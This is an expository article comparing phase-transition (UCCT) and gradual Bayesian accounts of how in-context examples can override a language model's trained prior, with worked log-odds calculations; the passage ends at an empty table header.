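# Can a few examples override what a language model learned in training? Phase-transition and gradual accounts of in-context learning

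## What it means for examples to override a prior

In-context learning is a change in a language model's answers that comes from examples in its prompt, while the model's weights (the numbers set in training) stay the same. The examples usually agree with what the model learned in training, but when they conflict with it, the model may follow the examples anyway. For example, a model asked for 8 - 3 answers 5. If the prompt first shows "7 - 4 = 11" and "5 - 2 = 7", the model may answer 11, as though the minus sign meant plus. Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, reports this flip in four models of the GPT-4 generation and explains it as a phase transition. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fit comparable reversals with a smooth formula in which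 evidence accumulates with each example. Choosing between these accounts is hard partly because "override" and "sharp" each have several meanings.

### Prompts, priors and log-odds

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The prompt is the text the user supplies. A worked example in the prompt is called a shot, and k is the number of shots.

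Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, popularized this way of using a model. Their GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and a window of 2,048 tokens, which typically fit 10 to 100 examples. They compared zero-shot prompts, which contain an instruction but no examples, with one-shot and few-shot prompts. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, define the procedure exactly. It joins k inputs and their labels into one string, adds a new input, and predicts whichever label is the most likely continuation. No step changes the weights, so the examples can affect the prediction only by shifting those probabilities.

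The prior is what the model would answer, and how strongly it favors that answer, before it sees any examples (k = 0). Researchers measure it from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Brown and colleagues scored multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the options. Bigelow and colleagues, whose main questions allow only Yes or No, used the probabilities of those two tokens. Without access to the probabilities, researchers have to sample many answers and count them, which gives only a coarse estimate. For example, if an answer never appears in a hundred samples, its prior could be 1% or 0.001%.

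The format of the question should also stay the same between k = 0 and the later prompts. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Brown and colleagues suggest that models may need several examples before they recognise the pattern. But their zero-shot prompt had a different format from the other two, which may explain some of the drop from zero examples to one.

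Percentages are an awkward scale for this subject because a rise from 0.1% to 1% looks negligible but is a tenfold gain. Odds are p/(1-p), where p is the probability of the answer that the examples support. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | -6.91 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | -4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | -2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
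| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

A strong prior against the examples appears as a large negative number in the last column. Evidence per example is how much one more example adds to the log-odds of the rule it supports. The threshold, k50, is the number of examples at which the model follows them half the time. The transition width is the number of additional examples needed to raise that rate from 10% to 90%. For a single question, this requires an increase of about 4.39 in log-odds, so if every example adds the same amount e, the width is 4.39/e.

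### Four behaviours that look like an override

A model overrides its prior when it applies the rule shown in the examples to a new case where the prior gives a different answer. Several behaviours can produce output that fits the rule, and they support quite different conclusions about what a few examples can do.

A model may use the examples to identify a task it already knew, which is called task recognition. Training included plenty of addition, for instance, so two examples need only show that addition applies. Task learning is harder, because the model must acquire an input-output rule that training did not supply. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated the two by changing the labels in 16 classification datasets. Random labels carry no information about the rule, so any accuracy above chance must come from recognising the task.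 Abstract labels, such as digits reassigned for each prompt, remove the clues to the task's identity, so the model has to use the pairing of inputs with labels. With random labels and eight examples, even a 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 points, and neither larger models nor more examples improved much on that. With abstract labels, accuracy rose with both model size and the number of examples. At 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 did as well with abstract labels as with the correct, natural ones.

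Whether the minus-as-plus case counts as recognition depends on how broadly recognition is defined. Pan and colleagues define it narrowly, as identifying a task without relying on which label goes with which input. The arithmetic examples work only through that pairing (7 - 4 goes with 11), so by this definition the flip is not recognition. Yet addition is plainly a task the model learned in training. Pan and colleagues concede that large models may map new patterns back onto concepts they already have, which would be an advanced form of recognition. For judging overrides, it seems better to define recognition broadly, as using examples to identify any task already learned, which would include the arithmetic flip.

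Theoretical work supports the view that much in-context learning is of this kind. Wies and colleagues prove that a model can efficiently identify a task from examples when its training data is a mixture of many tasks. Their proof assumes that every task has a fixed minimum probability in the mixture, so it does not cover a rule that was absent from the mixture. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition went with worse in-context learning.

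A model may also answer correctly because the prompt states the new rule. If the prompt includes "in this exercise, the minus sign means plus", a correct answer of 11 shows that the model follows instructions, and the examples may have contributed nothing. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 got better at removing stray symbols from words when given a task description, and also when given more examples. Results from a prompt with both therefore cannot show how much the examples contributed alone. Chang's prompt is better in this respect because it does not state the rule.

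The last possibility is that the model copies an answer from the prompt. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that after these heads form, a model gets worse at predicting a token that breaks with the earlier sequence. In Chang's prompt, the answer 11 already appears in the first example, since 7 + 4 and 8 + 3 have the same sum, so a model could pass by repeating it. The query 9 - 3 would be a better test, because 12 appears nowhere in the examples. Copying and recognition do seem to be separable. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that models could recognise a task whether or not the prompt contained examples similar to the query.

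### Three meanings of "sharp"

The weakest claim is that the curve is steep. Suppose a model gives the rule in the examples a prior probability of 0.1%, and each example adds 3.45 to the log-odds. The probability is then 3% after one example, 50% after two and 97% after three. On a graph this looks like a step about 1.3 examples wide, but the formula behind it is smooth everywhere. Bigelow and colleagues observe S-shaped curves of this family in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, over dozens of examples. They describe "distinct phases" and a phase boundary, although their formula has no discontinuity. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "phase" alone which account an author supports.

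A scoring rule can also make a gradual change in the underlying probabilities look like a jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) explain how in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts as correct only when all L of its tokens are right, the score is roughly p to the power L. For a five-digit answer with one token per digit, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises the score from 3% to 17% to 59%. They then tested this on GPT-3 models adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy rose abruptly with model size, but when they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was gradual.

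Single-token answers are prone to a similar distortion. Software that always picks the most likely token will print 5 when 11 has a probability of 49%, and 11 when it has 51%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a score grows smoothly with scale *s*, for example as *a* log *s* + *b*, but is reported only as above or below a pass mark. The reported result jumps from 0 to 1 at the pass mark, even though the score keeps growing smoothly.

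Researchers still dispute how much of the evidence for jumps this explains. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored two sets of exam questions with continuous metrics, including the probability of the correct choice. Performance still began to improve only once the training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also concludes that continuous metrics smooth some jumps and leave others. The scoring rule is therefore the first thing to check, but a jump that remains under a continuous metric does not prove a discontinuity, because a smooth curve can also turn upward at a tipping point.

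Physicists use "phase transition" much more strictly. A phase transition involves an order parameter, which is the property that changes, and a control parameter, such as temperature, which an experimenter varies. *Theories of Matter* (Kadanoff, 2010) describes a first-order transition as one in which the order parameter jumps discontinuously. Other transitions show a kink or some other singularity. Kadanoff adds that a truly sharp transition requires an infinity somewhere in the system, usually in its size. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) explains that a finite sum of exponentials is always smooth, so only an infinite sum can have a singularity. Real materials contain so many particles that the infinite case describes them very well.

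For in-context learning, the rate of following the examples could serve as the order parameter and k as the control parameter. The counterpart of system size is much less obvious. A language model also computes its token probabilities from a finite sum of exponentials, and k takes only whole-number values, so no single model's curve can show a discontinuity in this sense. Anyone who claims a phase transition has to identify a quantity that grows and show that the change approaches a true jump or kink as that quantity increases.

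Machine-learning papers seldom meet this standard. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes "phase transition" as a broad term for any abrupt change in a behaviour or metric. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) is more careful, warning that an S-shaped performance curve alone does not imply a transition like those in physics.

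### Number of examples, model size and training

Reports of jumps also differ in which variable they change. The override dispute is about changing the number of examples given to one fixed model. Even on the same test, results vary between models. In *MatheMagic* (2025), which uses arithmetic with altered rules, GPT-5 improved steadily up to about 32 examples and then levelled off, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters improved only from 17.4% with no examples to 19.4% with 64.

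Claims about emergent abilities describe how performance changes with model size or training compute, usually with the number of examples held fixed. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, report that GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a benchmark of short arithmetic problems until about 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. They call this a phase transition, meaning a dramatic change that could not have been predicted from smaller models. They also caution that exact-match scoring may hide gradual improvement, but they doubt that this is the full explanation, because classification tasks show the same pattern.

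Other work follows a model through training, or varies the training data. Induction heads appear during a fairly short window of training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in a simplified transformer, the time until they appear grows with the square of the context length. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports a "phase transition" on one in-context measure once the training data size passes 2,000, and on another once it passes 20,000. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) examines a more exact result, in which a model memorises its training tasks when a measure of task diversity is below 1 and generalises from examples when it is above 1.

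None of these findings shows that a trained model changes abruptly as examples accumulate in its prompt. The ability to learn from examples could appear suddenly in training and then work gradually within a prompt, or the reverse. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains transitions during training but leaves transitions within a prompt to future work.

### What a judge has to ask

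A claim that a few examples overrode a prior through a phase transition contains four separate questions, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. Did the examples win? The test needs a new case whose answer appears nowhere in the prompt, no sentence that states the rule, and the same question at k = 0 for comparison.
2. How many examples did it take? A model that answers 5 at k = 0 and 11 at k = 2 shows only that the threshold lies somewhere in between. Locating it, and measuring the width, takes several values of k and many questions.
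3. Did the strength of the prior set that number? Someone has to measure the prior beforehand, across tasks or models where it differs, and check that stronger priors need more examples. A single flip fits almost any account.
4. Was the change discontinuous? Right-or-wrong scores cannot settle this. It takes answer probabilities, and a comparison across systems of increasing size to see whether the curve approaches a true jump or kink.

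## The theory that overriding is a phase transition

The most developed phase-transition account of overriding is UCCT, a theory that Edward Chang of Stanford University and two co-authors have revised several times since June 2025. It treats a trained model as a store of patterns, and the examples in a prompt as cues that activate one of them. On this view, the examples "7 - 4 = 11" and "5 - 2 = 7" make the model's existing pattern for addition stronger than its pattern for subtraction, without teaching it anything new. UCCT is therefore a theory of task recognition in the broad sense. It is also a phase-transition theory because it claims that a small change in the examples can switch the model abruptly from one pattern to the other.

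### How the theory changed

*The Unified Cognitive Consciousness Theory for Language Models* (Chang, Kaya and Chang, 2025) first appeared on 2 June 2025, and a fifth version followed on 28 November. The August version, titled *Unified Cognitive Consciousness Theory*, describes language models as "unconscious pattern repositories" that produce apparent reasoning only when something outside the model anchors a pattern to a task. An anchor can be a set of worked examples, a retrieved document, fine-tuning data or an instruction to argue one side of a debate. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it is not in-context learning, but the theory applies the same formula to it.

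Chang motivates the theory with the example of a four-year-old who learns the word "cat" from four labelled photographs. The child needs only four because years of looking at animals have already formed the cluster that the word names. Chang later cites a test of this idea with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Cat photographs used as anchors captured 96.4% of the other animals tested but only 9.1% of the vehicles. The examples seem to pick out a neighbourhood of related patterns broader than the concept of a cat.

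In November, Chang and colleagues renamed the theory Unified Contextual Control Theory, which kept the initials and dropped the reference to consciousness. The formula stayed the same. Chang made larger changes in the 2026 position paper, which put a weight on one term, redefined how to measure the other two, and abandoned the critical value central to the earlier theorem.

### The terms of the formula

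The 2025 versions define anchoring strength as

S = ρ_d - d_r - log k

Effective support, ρ_d, is how strongly the examples activate a pattern the model already has. Mismatch, d_r, is how far that pattern lies from what the model would do without examples. The last term is a penalty that rises with the number of examples, from zero for one example to 0.69 for two and 2.08 for eight. The 2026 version multiplies this penalty by a weight, γ.

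The formula breaks down at k = 0. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a prompt with no examples would have infinite anchoring strength. Yet Chang and colleagues apply the formula to debate prompts that they label k = 0, and conclude that the anchoring strength exceeds the critical value.

Support and mismatch are abstract, so the theory depends on how researchers measure them. The proposed measures have changed considerably. Several rely on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent pieces of text. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction.

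| Version | Effective support, ρ_d | Mismatch, d_r |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, main measure | Inverse of the average distance between the examples' embeddings | 1 minus the cosine similarity between the model's zero-shot state and the pattern in the examples |
| August 2025, layer by layer | Inverse of the average cosine distance between the examples | Cosine distance between the instruction and the centre of the examples |
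| November 2025 | Cohesion of the target pattern in the model's representations | Mismatch from prior knowledge |
| 2026 | Agreement among repeated samples of the model's reasoning | Sensitivity of the output to small changes in the prompt |

The main August measure of support captures how similar the examples are to one another, not how well they support a rule. A prompt that repeated "7 - 4 = 11" eight times would have infinite support because the distance between its examples would be zero, although the repetitions add no information about the rule. The scale is also arbitrary. Doubling every number in the embeddings would halve ρ_d but leave the cosine-based d_r unchanged, so subtracting one from the other has no fixed meaning unless each term has its own weight.

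The 2026 measures are closer to behaviour, but they almost measure the result they are meant to predict. If 95 of 100 samples answer 11, agreement is high because the model is already following the examples. Such a score can predict an override only if someone estimates it beforehand or on different questions.

Mismatch has also lost its original meaning. A model that answers 5 however the question is worded has a very strong prior, but its mismatch would be low under the new measure because its output is stable. Chang, however, reports high mismatch while the prior dominates, very high mismatch during the transition and low mismatch afterwards. Since mismatch changes as examples are added, it cannot also be a fixed measure of the prior they had to overcome.

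### The critical value and the threshold theorem

In the August version, the probability that the examples succeed follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as S increases. With the standard sigmoid, S is the log-odds of success. Chang and colleagues distinguish easy tasks, with high support and low mismatch, from difficult ones, and call a task impossible if the model has no matching pattern.

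They then state a theorem about a critical value, S_c. The model does little better than chance when S is clearly below S_c, and nearly as well as it can with the right pattern when S is clearly above it. The width of the transition, in units of S, is of order 1/√n, where n is the "effective evidence strength", so quadrupling n should halve the width. The proof sets n equal to k, the number of examples.

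A claim of a phase transition needs a theorem of this form, in which the change sharpens as n grows. But the number of examples can't easily serve as n in an override experiment, because it is also what the experimenter varies. A physicist can study larger and larger samples of a material held just below its critical temperature, but an experimenter can't hold a prompt at three examples while the number of examples goes to infinity. If n measured something else, such as the information in each example, the theorem might be testable, but the experiment would have to vary n separately from k.

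The theorem also conflicts with the sigmoid rule. A standard sigmoid rises from 10% to 90% over 4.39 units of S, whatever n is, but the theorem requires that interval to shrink towards zero as n grows. The two would agree only if the sigmoid grew steeper with n, and the rule as written has no term that makes it do so.

The critical value is itself odd. The proof defines it as

S_c = (1/2τ) log((M - 1)/δ)

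where M is the number of competing patterns, τ controls the sharpness of the transition and δ is the "desired confidence level". The analyst chooses δ. If M is 101 and τ is 0.5, S_c is 6.9 for δ = 0.1 and 9.2 for δ = 0.01, with no change in the model or the prompt. The boiling point of water does not depend on how confident the observer wants to be. Elsewhere in the same paper, the critical value for few-shot prompts is d_r/ρ_d, an expression that contains neither M nor δ.

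### Problems in the derivation

The most obvious problem is the sign of the log k term, which is negative in the statement of the theory. But in the study of arithmetic in different number bases, Chang and colleagues fitted a sigmoid of ρ_d - d_r + log k and concluded that the results validated the anchoring-strength formula.

The two signs lead to opposite predictions. If ρ_d - d_r stays at 2 as examples accumulate, the success rate with the minus sign falls from 88% at one example to 79% at two and 48% at eight. With the plus sign, it rises from 88% to 94% and then 98% at the same example counts.

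With the plus sign, success does rise with k, but slowly. The odds of success become proportional to k, so moving from 10% to 90% success takes 81 times as many examples. The rises in the number-base study happen over a far narrower range, so the formula as written cannot account for them.

A deeper problem lies in the proof of the theorem. It starts from Bayes' rule, which says how to revise the probability of a hypothesis as evidence arrives. The probability of a pattern P after n examples is proportional to exp(n f_n(P)), where f_n(P) combines the average fit of P to each example with a term for P's initial advantage. As n grows, according to the proof, f_n(P) approaches

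E[log p(a|P)] + S(P)/(τn)

The first term is the expected log-probability of an example a if P is the right pattern. The second contains anchoring strength divided by n, so it shrinks toward zero as examples accumulate. When the whole expression is multiplied by n, the total fit to the examples changes in proportion to n, while anchoring strength contributes S/τ however many examples there are. Anchoring strength therefore gives a pattern a fixed advantage, which enough evidence can overcome however large it is. The log k inside S does not affect this result, because it is the same in every pattern's score and cancels when two patterns are compared.

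The steep curve described earlier, with a prior of 0.1% and 3.45 added to the log-odds per example, has this form, with log-odds of -6.9 + 3.45k. That expression contains no critical value of S, and a lower S would delay the switch without preventing it. The proof therefore starts from an equation in which evidence adds up smoothly, which is essentially the gradual account.

Yet according to the proof's first lemma, when S is below the critical value, more examples make it exponentially less likely that the right pattern gets most of the probability. The lemma relies on McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a quantity is likely to stray from its average but does not determine where that average lies. If each new example favours addition, the average moves towards addition, and the lemma needs a separate argument that the average stays away from it.

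The same document contains a second proof, in different notation, in which anchoring strength does not vanish. It sets the expected evidence from each example equal to the difference in anchoring strength between the two patterns, so anchoring strength matters more as n grows, as the theorem requires. But setting them equal assumes the link between support, mismatch and evidence that the theory is supposed to establish. It also conflicts with the log k term, because the proof treats the examples as independent draws from one distribution, so the expected evidence from each cannot depend on how many there are. And because the pattern with the higher score wins, a separate critical value is unnecessary.

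Even a sound proof that the model settles on one pattern would not establish a phase transition. Suppose someone tosses a coin to learn whether it is fair or lands heads 60% of the time. If it is biased, a few hundred tosses will usually make them almost certain of it. Each head adds 0.18 to the log-odds of bias and each tail subtracts 0.22 throughout, so nothing about the process changes when the probability of bias passes 50%.

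A true discontinuity appears in one limiting case. If the evidence per example varies across a series of tasks from slightly negative to slightly positive, and each task has an unlimited number of examples, the winning hypothesis changes abruptly where the evidence per example crosses zero. This jump is between tasks with unlimited examples, so it does not imply that one model's answers jump between the second example and the third.

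### The 2026 rule: the higher score wins

The 2026 paper removes the critical value. For a given query, Chang compares the score of the rule in the examples with the score of the prior rule, and the model follows whichever is higher. The switch happens where the gap

ΔS = S(examples' rule) - S(prior rule)

changes sign. Chang calls this "Max-S selection" and stresses that the threshold now follows from a comparison, so nobody has to choose or fit a cutoff. The change also gives a simpler reading of ambiguous examples. When models split between two rules that both fit the same arithmetic examples, Chang and colleagues had attributed the split to an S close to the critical value. Under the new rule, the models may simply rank the candidates differently.

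However, the rule now assumes that the change is abrupt. If a model always follows the higher score, its behaviour will change in a single step even when both scores change smoothly, as happens when software always prints the most likely token. Chang's accuracy figures include intermediate values, so either the choice is noisy or the threshold varies between questions. The rule does not specify which, so it cannot predict the width of the transition.

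The new rule also makes the surprising prediction that adding examples can eventually weaken their effect. Support levels off as examples accumulate, but the penalty γ log k keeps rising, so the score for the examples' rule peaks and then declines. Chang divides the curve into three zones. The model follows its prior when there are too few examples, follows the examples in the middle zone, and goes back to its prior when there are too many, which he calls "over-baiting".

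In an invented case, support is 6k/(k + 1), which levels off at 6, mismatch and γ are both 1, and the prior's score is 2.2. The examples' rule scores 2.0 at one example, which is below the prior's score. It scores 2.3 at two, peaks at 2.4 around four, and falls below 2.2 again at ten. The model would follow the examples from k = 2 to k = 9 and otherwise answer from its prior.

This requires the cost to count against the examples' rule but not the prior rule, since a cost common to both would cancel. Chang describes it as a price for context, which should be higher in noisy or resource-limited settings. That makes sense for an engineer who pays for every token, but it is less clear why the cost should affect which answer a model gives. Long prompts may well distract models, but that would be a separate mechanism, with no obvious reason to follow a logarithm.

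Chang also likens the penalty for adding examples to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard formula for choosing between statistical models. BIC penalises each extra parameter by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of observations. But the advantage of a better-fitting model normally grows in proportion to the number of observations, which is faster, so more data makes BIC more likely to pick the right model. Over-baiting assumes instead that the benefit of further examples runs out while the penalty keeps growing.

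### The best defence of the minus sign

The best reply to the objection about signs is that adding an example may raise support as well as k, and support may rise by more than the log k term subtracts. Chang (2026) takes this position. It could also reconcile the two signs in the August version, because if support grows as 2 log k, subtracting log k leaves a net gain of log k.

The reply is reasonable, but the August measure of support does not fit it. That measure depends on the average distance between examples, and drawing more examples from the same pool does not, on average, bring them closer together. The 2026 measure could rise with k, since samples may agree more as the rule becomes clearer, but it overlaps with the outcome.

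The reply also brings UCCT much closer to the rival theory. Suppose each example adds 3.45 to support and γ is 1. Going from one example to two then adds a penalty of 0.69, for a net gain of 2.76. If S is again treated as the log-odds of success, the curve is smooth and slightly less steep than it would be without the penalty. The two theories would differ clearly only after support levelled off.

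### Predictions that could fail

The theory still makes several testable predictions. The first is that the threshold should depend on the strength of the prior. Chang proposes testing this by keeping a rule fixed while varying how familiar its presentation is. Higher support or lower mismatch should then reduce the number of examples required. A gradual account makes the same prediction, so confirming it would not show that a phase transition had occurred, while a failed prediction would count against both accounts.

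Abrupt onset is a more distinctive prediction. A small change in the examples should change behaviour more than even a steep smooth curve would. Chang adds that the model should be least stable in the middle of the transition, and he reports that answers there were the most sensitive to paraphrase. He compares this to critical fluctuations, the large swings that physical systems show near a critical point. But any two-way choice varies most when the odds are even, because its variance, p(1 - p), is highest at p = 0.5. The instability would be evidence of a phase transition only if it exceeded that baseline or grew with some measure of system size.

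Chang and colleagues also predict hysteresis, meaning that the threshold for switching a behaviour on differs from the threshold for switching it off. In a magnet, for example, reversing the external field does not reverse the magnetisation until the reversed field is strong enough. As evidence, they report that fine-tuning a model on one number base harmed its performance on other bases by different amounts. This result shows an asymmetry between tasks after the weights changed, but it does not compare the thresholds for switching a behaviour on and off.

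It is also unclear what the path would be within a prompt. A model with fixed weights keeps no memory of an earlier prompt, so deleting examples returns it exactly to its earlier behaviour. A test would have to add ordinary subtraction examples after the altered ones and compare the result with that of the same examples in the opposite order. Even then, a difference could arise because the model gives more weight to recent examples, which is also compatible with a smooth account.

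A reversal at large k would be the most striking confirmation of the theory, because simply accumulating consistent evidence does not produce one. Chang writes that across his demonstrations "over-baiting reverses the gain", but the accuracy results he reports stop at eight examples and show no decline. GPT-5's plateau in *MatheMagic* is consistent with saturating support, but it is not a reversal.

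Failing to find a reversal would not refute the theory either, unless someone had measured γ first. In the invented case above, halving γ moves the return to the prior from 10 examples to about 260. Chang gives ways to estimate k, support and mismatch, but not γ, so a defender could always say the prompt was too short.

The last prediction is that transition curves have the same shape across tasks and model families. Fitting a separate sigmoid to each task does not test this, because rescaling the midpoints and slopes makes any two sigmoids coincide. The August formula with the plus sign is more exact. It implies that the transition width is always about 8.9 times the threshold, which a few well-measured curves could refute.

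Chang makes one prediction with a numerical margin, but it concerns a causal reasoning benchmark and the need for a control system around the model, not how many examples override a prior. He also concedes that UCCT is "a descriptive framework, not a predictive calculus" and needs broader empirical coverage. For example, when GPT-3.5 kept answering 5 after the two altered examples, Chang attributed this to a higher mismatch without reporting a value measured in advance. If the model had answered 11, he could have used the same formula to attribute that to a lower mismatch.

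## The theory that evidence accumulates gradually

The gradual account treats each example as evidence. Each example that fits a rule raises the odds of that rule by some factor, and the model's answers change once that rule is more likely than not.

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose that only two rules are in play. Rule A is the one the examples follow, and rule B is the one the model would apply without them. For the altered minus sign, A is addition and B is subtraction. Bayes' rule gives the odds of A after the model has seen the examples:

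P(A | examples) / P(B | examples) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(examples | A) / P(examples | B)]

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the examples would be under each rule. If the examples are independent of one another once the rule is fixed, and each has the same likelihood ratio r, then k examples multiply the odds by r to the power k. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition:

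L(k) = L(0) + k × e, where e = ln r

L(k) is the log-odds of rule A after k examples, and e is the evidence per example. The probability of A is 1/(1 + exp(-L(k))). If each rule gives one definite answer, this is also the probability that the model follows the examples.

The threshold is the value of k at which L(k) reaches zero, so k50 = -L(0)/e, or the prior deficit divided by the evidence per example. The transition width is still 2 ln 9 / e, or about 4.39/e. A stronger prior raises the threshold without changing the width, so it shifts the curve to the right without flattening it.

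The table below compares likelihood ratios of 900 and 3 per example, both starting from prior odds of 10,000 to 1 against the examples' rule.

| Examples | Probability with r = 900 | Probability with r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 8% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 99% | 0.09% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 0.8% |
| 6 | over 99.99% | 7% |
| 8 | over 99.99% | 40% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 86% |
| 12 | over 99.99% | 98% |

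With a ratio of 900, the threshold is 1.35 examples and the width is 0.65. An experimenter who tested this model at k = 0 and k = 2 would see a complete reversal, even though each example raised the log-odds by the same amount. A flip after two examples therefore does not require a discontinuity. With a ratio of 3, the same prior gives a threshold of about 8.4 and a width of 4, which most people would call gradual.

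Making the prior a hundred times stronger (1 to 1,000,000) moves the second threshold from 8.4 to 12.6 examples and leaves its width at 4, but it moves the first threshold only from 1.35 to 2.03. When each example carries a lot of evidence, even a hundredfold difference in priors raises the threshold by less than one example, so an experiment could easily miss it.

How sharp the transition looks also depends on the axis. If the axis shows the number of examples as a fraction of the threshold, the transition's width is 48% of the threshold for the weaker prior and 32% for the stronger one. On that axis, the curve approaches a step as the prior grows without limit, even though its width in examples stays the same. Anyone who claims that a transition sharpens should say whether they measured its width in examples or as a fraction of the threshold.

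### How much one example is worth

The likelihood ratio of a single example can plausibly vary widely between tasks. Suppose "7 - 4 = 11" would appear 0.1% of the time, as a misprint, if the minus sign has its usual meaning, and 90% of the time if it means plus. One such example then has a likelihood ratio of 900. An answer to a question about someone's tastes is much less informative. If people who fit a certain profile answer Yes 75% of the time and other people 25% of the time, a single Yes has a ratio of 3. The same process could therefore need two examples to override arithmetic and a dozen to change a set of opinions.

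Some examples carry no evidence. "6 - 0 = 6" is correct whether the minus sign means plus or minus, so its ratio is 1. A count of examples should therefore include only those for which the two rules give different answers.

The ratio also depends on the probability the model assigns to misprints. If that probability were 5%, the ratio for "7 - 4 = 11" would fall from 900 to 18 and the threshold would rise from 1.35 to 3.2. This flexibility is a strength of the gradual account but also a weakness, because when the prior and the evidence can both vary, the account can fit any single flip after the fact, as UCCT can. It can be tested by measuring the prior at k = 0 and then checking whether one value of e explains the whole curve.

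### From synthetic languages to scaling laws

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed the Bayesian account of in-context learning in *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They trained small models on artificial text from several hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit symbols. Predicting such text well requires inferring which process produced it, and a prompt full of examples from one process calls for the same inference. The inference is implicit because training rewards only the prediction of the next symbol.

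Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this idea into a formula for the whole curve. For two tasks, the expected probability of the next correct example after n examples is

p(n) = [ρ₊ P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋ P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊ P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ P₋^(Kn)]

Here ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the prior probabilities of the right task and the competing one, and P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of a correct example under each task. K is an efficiency factor that lets an example count for more or less than one Bayesian update. The belief inside this formula has log-odds of ln(ρ₊/ρ₋) + Kn ln(P₊/P₋), which is the sum derived above with e equal to K ln(P₊/P₋).

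The formula adds a ceiling to the simple calculation. The output is an average of P₊ and P₋, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each task. If P₊ is 0.8, the curve levels off at 80% however many examples the prompt contains, because the model applies the rule imperfectly even when it assigns the rule a probability near 1.

Arora and colleagues first tested the formula on small models that they trained on text from five hidden Markov models, each equally common. The true priors were therefore equal, and the priors they recovered from the curves were noisy but roughly equal. Longer examples produced a higher K, as expected if they carry more information. The team then compared the formula with two power laws and a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of n). All four fitted the full curves about equally well. When the team fitted only the first 5% of each curve and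 predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula had the smallest error, at 4.9% of the average probability, compared with 6.2% for the simple power law and 8.1% for the logistic.

The advantage mostly disappeared in real models. Across seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the four formulas had average errors between 16.0% and 16.8%, with the logistic slightly ahead. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that the models' behavior is compatible with a Bayesian interpretation, but do not claim to have proved it. The comparison also can't show whether a smooth curve fits better than a discontinuous one, because all four formulas are smooth.

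### Retrieving a task and learning a new one

Often more than two hypotheses are needed, and Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, analyse a mathematical model with many. Each task is a linear function that turns an input x into a label y. The training tasks fall into clusters, each with a typical function and a typical range of inputs.

When the best possible predictor receives examples, it re-weights the clusters, giving more probability to those that fit the examples, and shifts the centre of each cluster towards the function that the examples show. If the clusters are tight, re-weighting dominates at first. Lin and Lee call this task retrieval. It corresponds to task recognition and is the two-hypothesis calculation with more hypotheses. After many examples the shift dominates, and the predictor can learn a function outside every cluster.

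This explains how extra examples can make a model perform worse before it performs better. Re-weighting depends on the inputs as well as the labels, so questions that resemble the wrong task count as evidence for it. Lin and Lee gave GPT-3.5 an English question about the colour of an apple, its Korean translation, and then an English question about the colour of a banana. The model should have translated the second question into Korean, but it answered in Korean that bananas are yellow.

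Lin and Lee prove that such an early rise in error must occur when the clusters are tight enough and the most misleading task produces a larger error than the model makes with no examples. In one of their simulations, the wrong task gained weight until about 32 examples, after which the error fell. They offer the same explanation for GPT-3's dip at one example on LAMBADA. This is plausible, but the change of prompt format on that test is a simpler possible explanation.

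Lin and Lee's experiment with GPT-4 is more directly relevant to whether examples can override training. Each prompt showed pairs of two-digit numbers joined by "(?)", with answers one higher than the sum, such as 73(?)80 = 154. They recorded how often GPT-4 gave the ordinary sum and how often it gave the sum plus one. The log-odds in the last column are calculated from their error rates.

| Examples | Ordinary sum | Sum plus one | Log-odds of sum plus one |
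|---|---|---|---|
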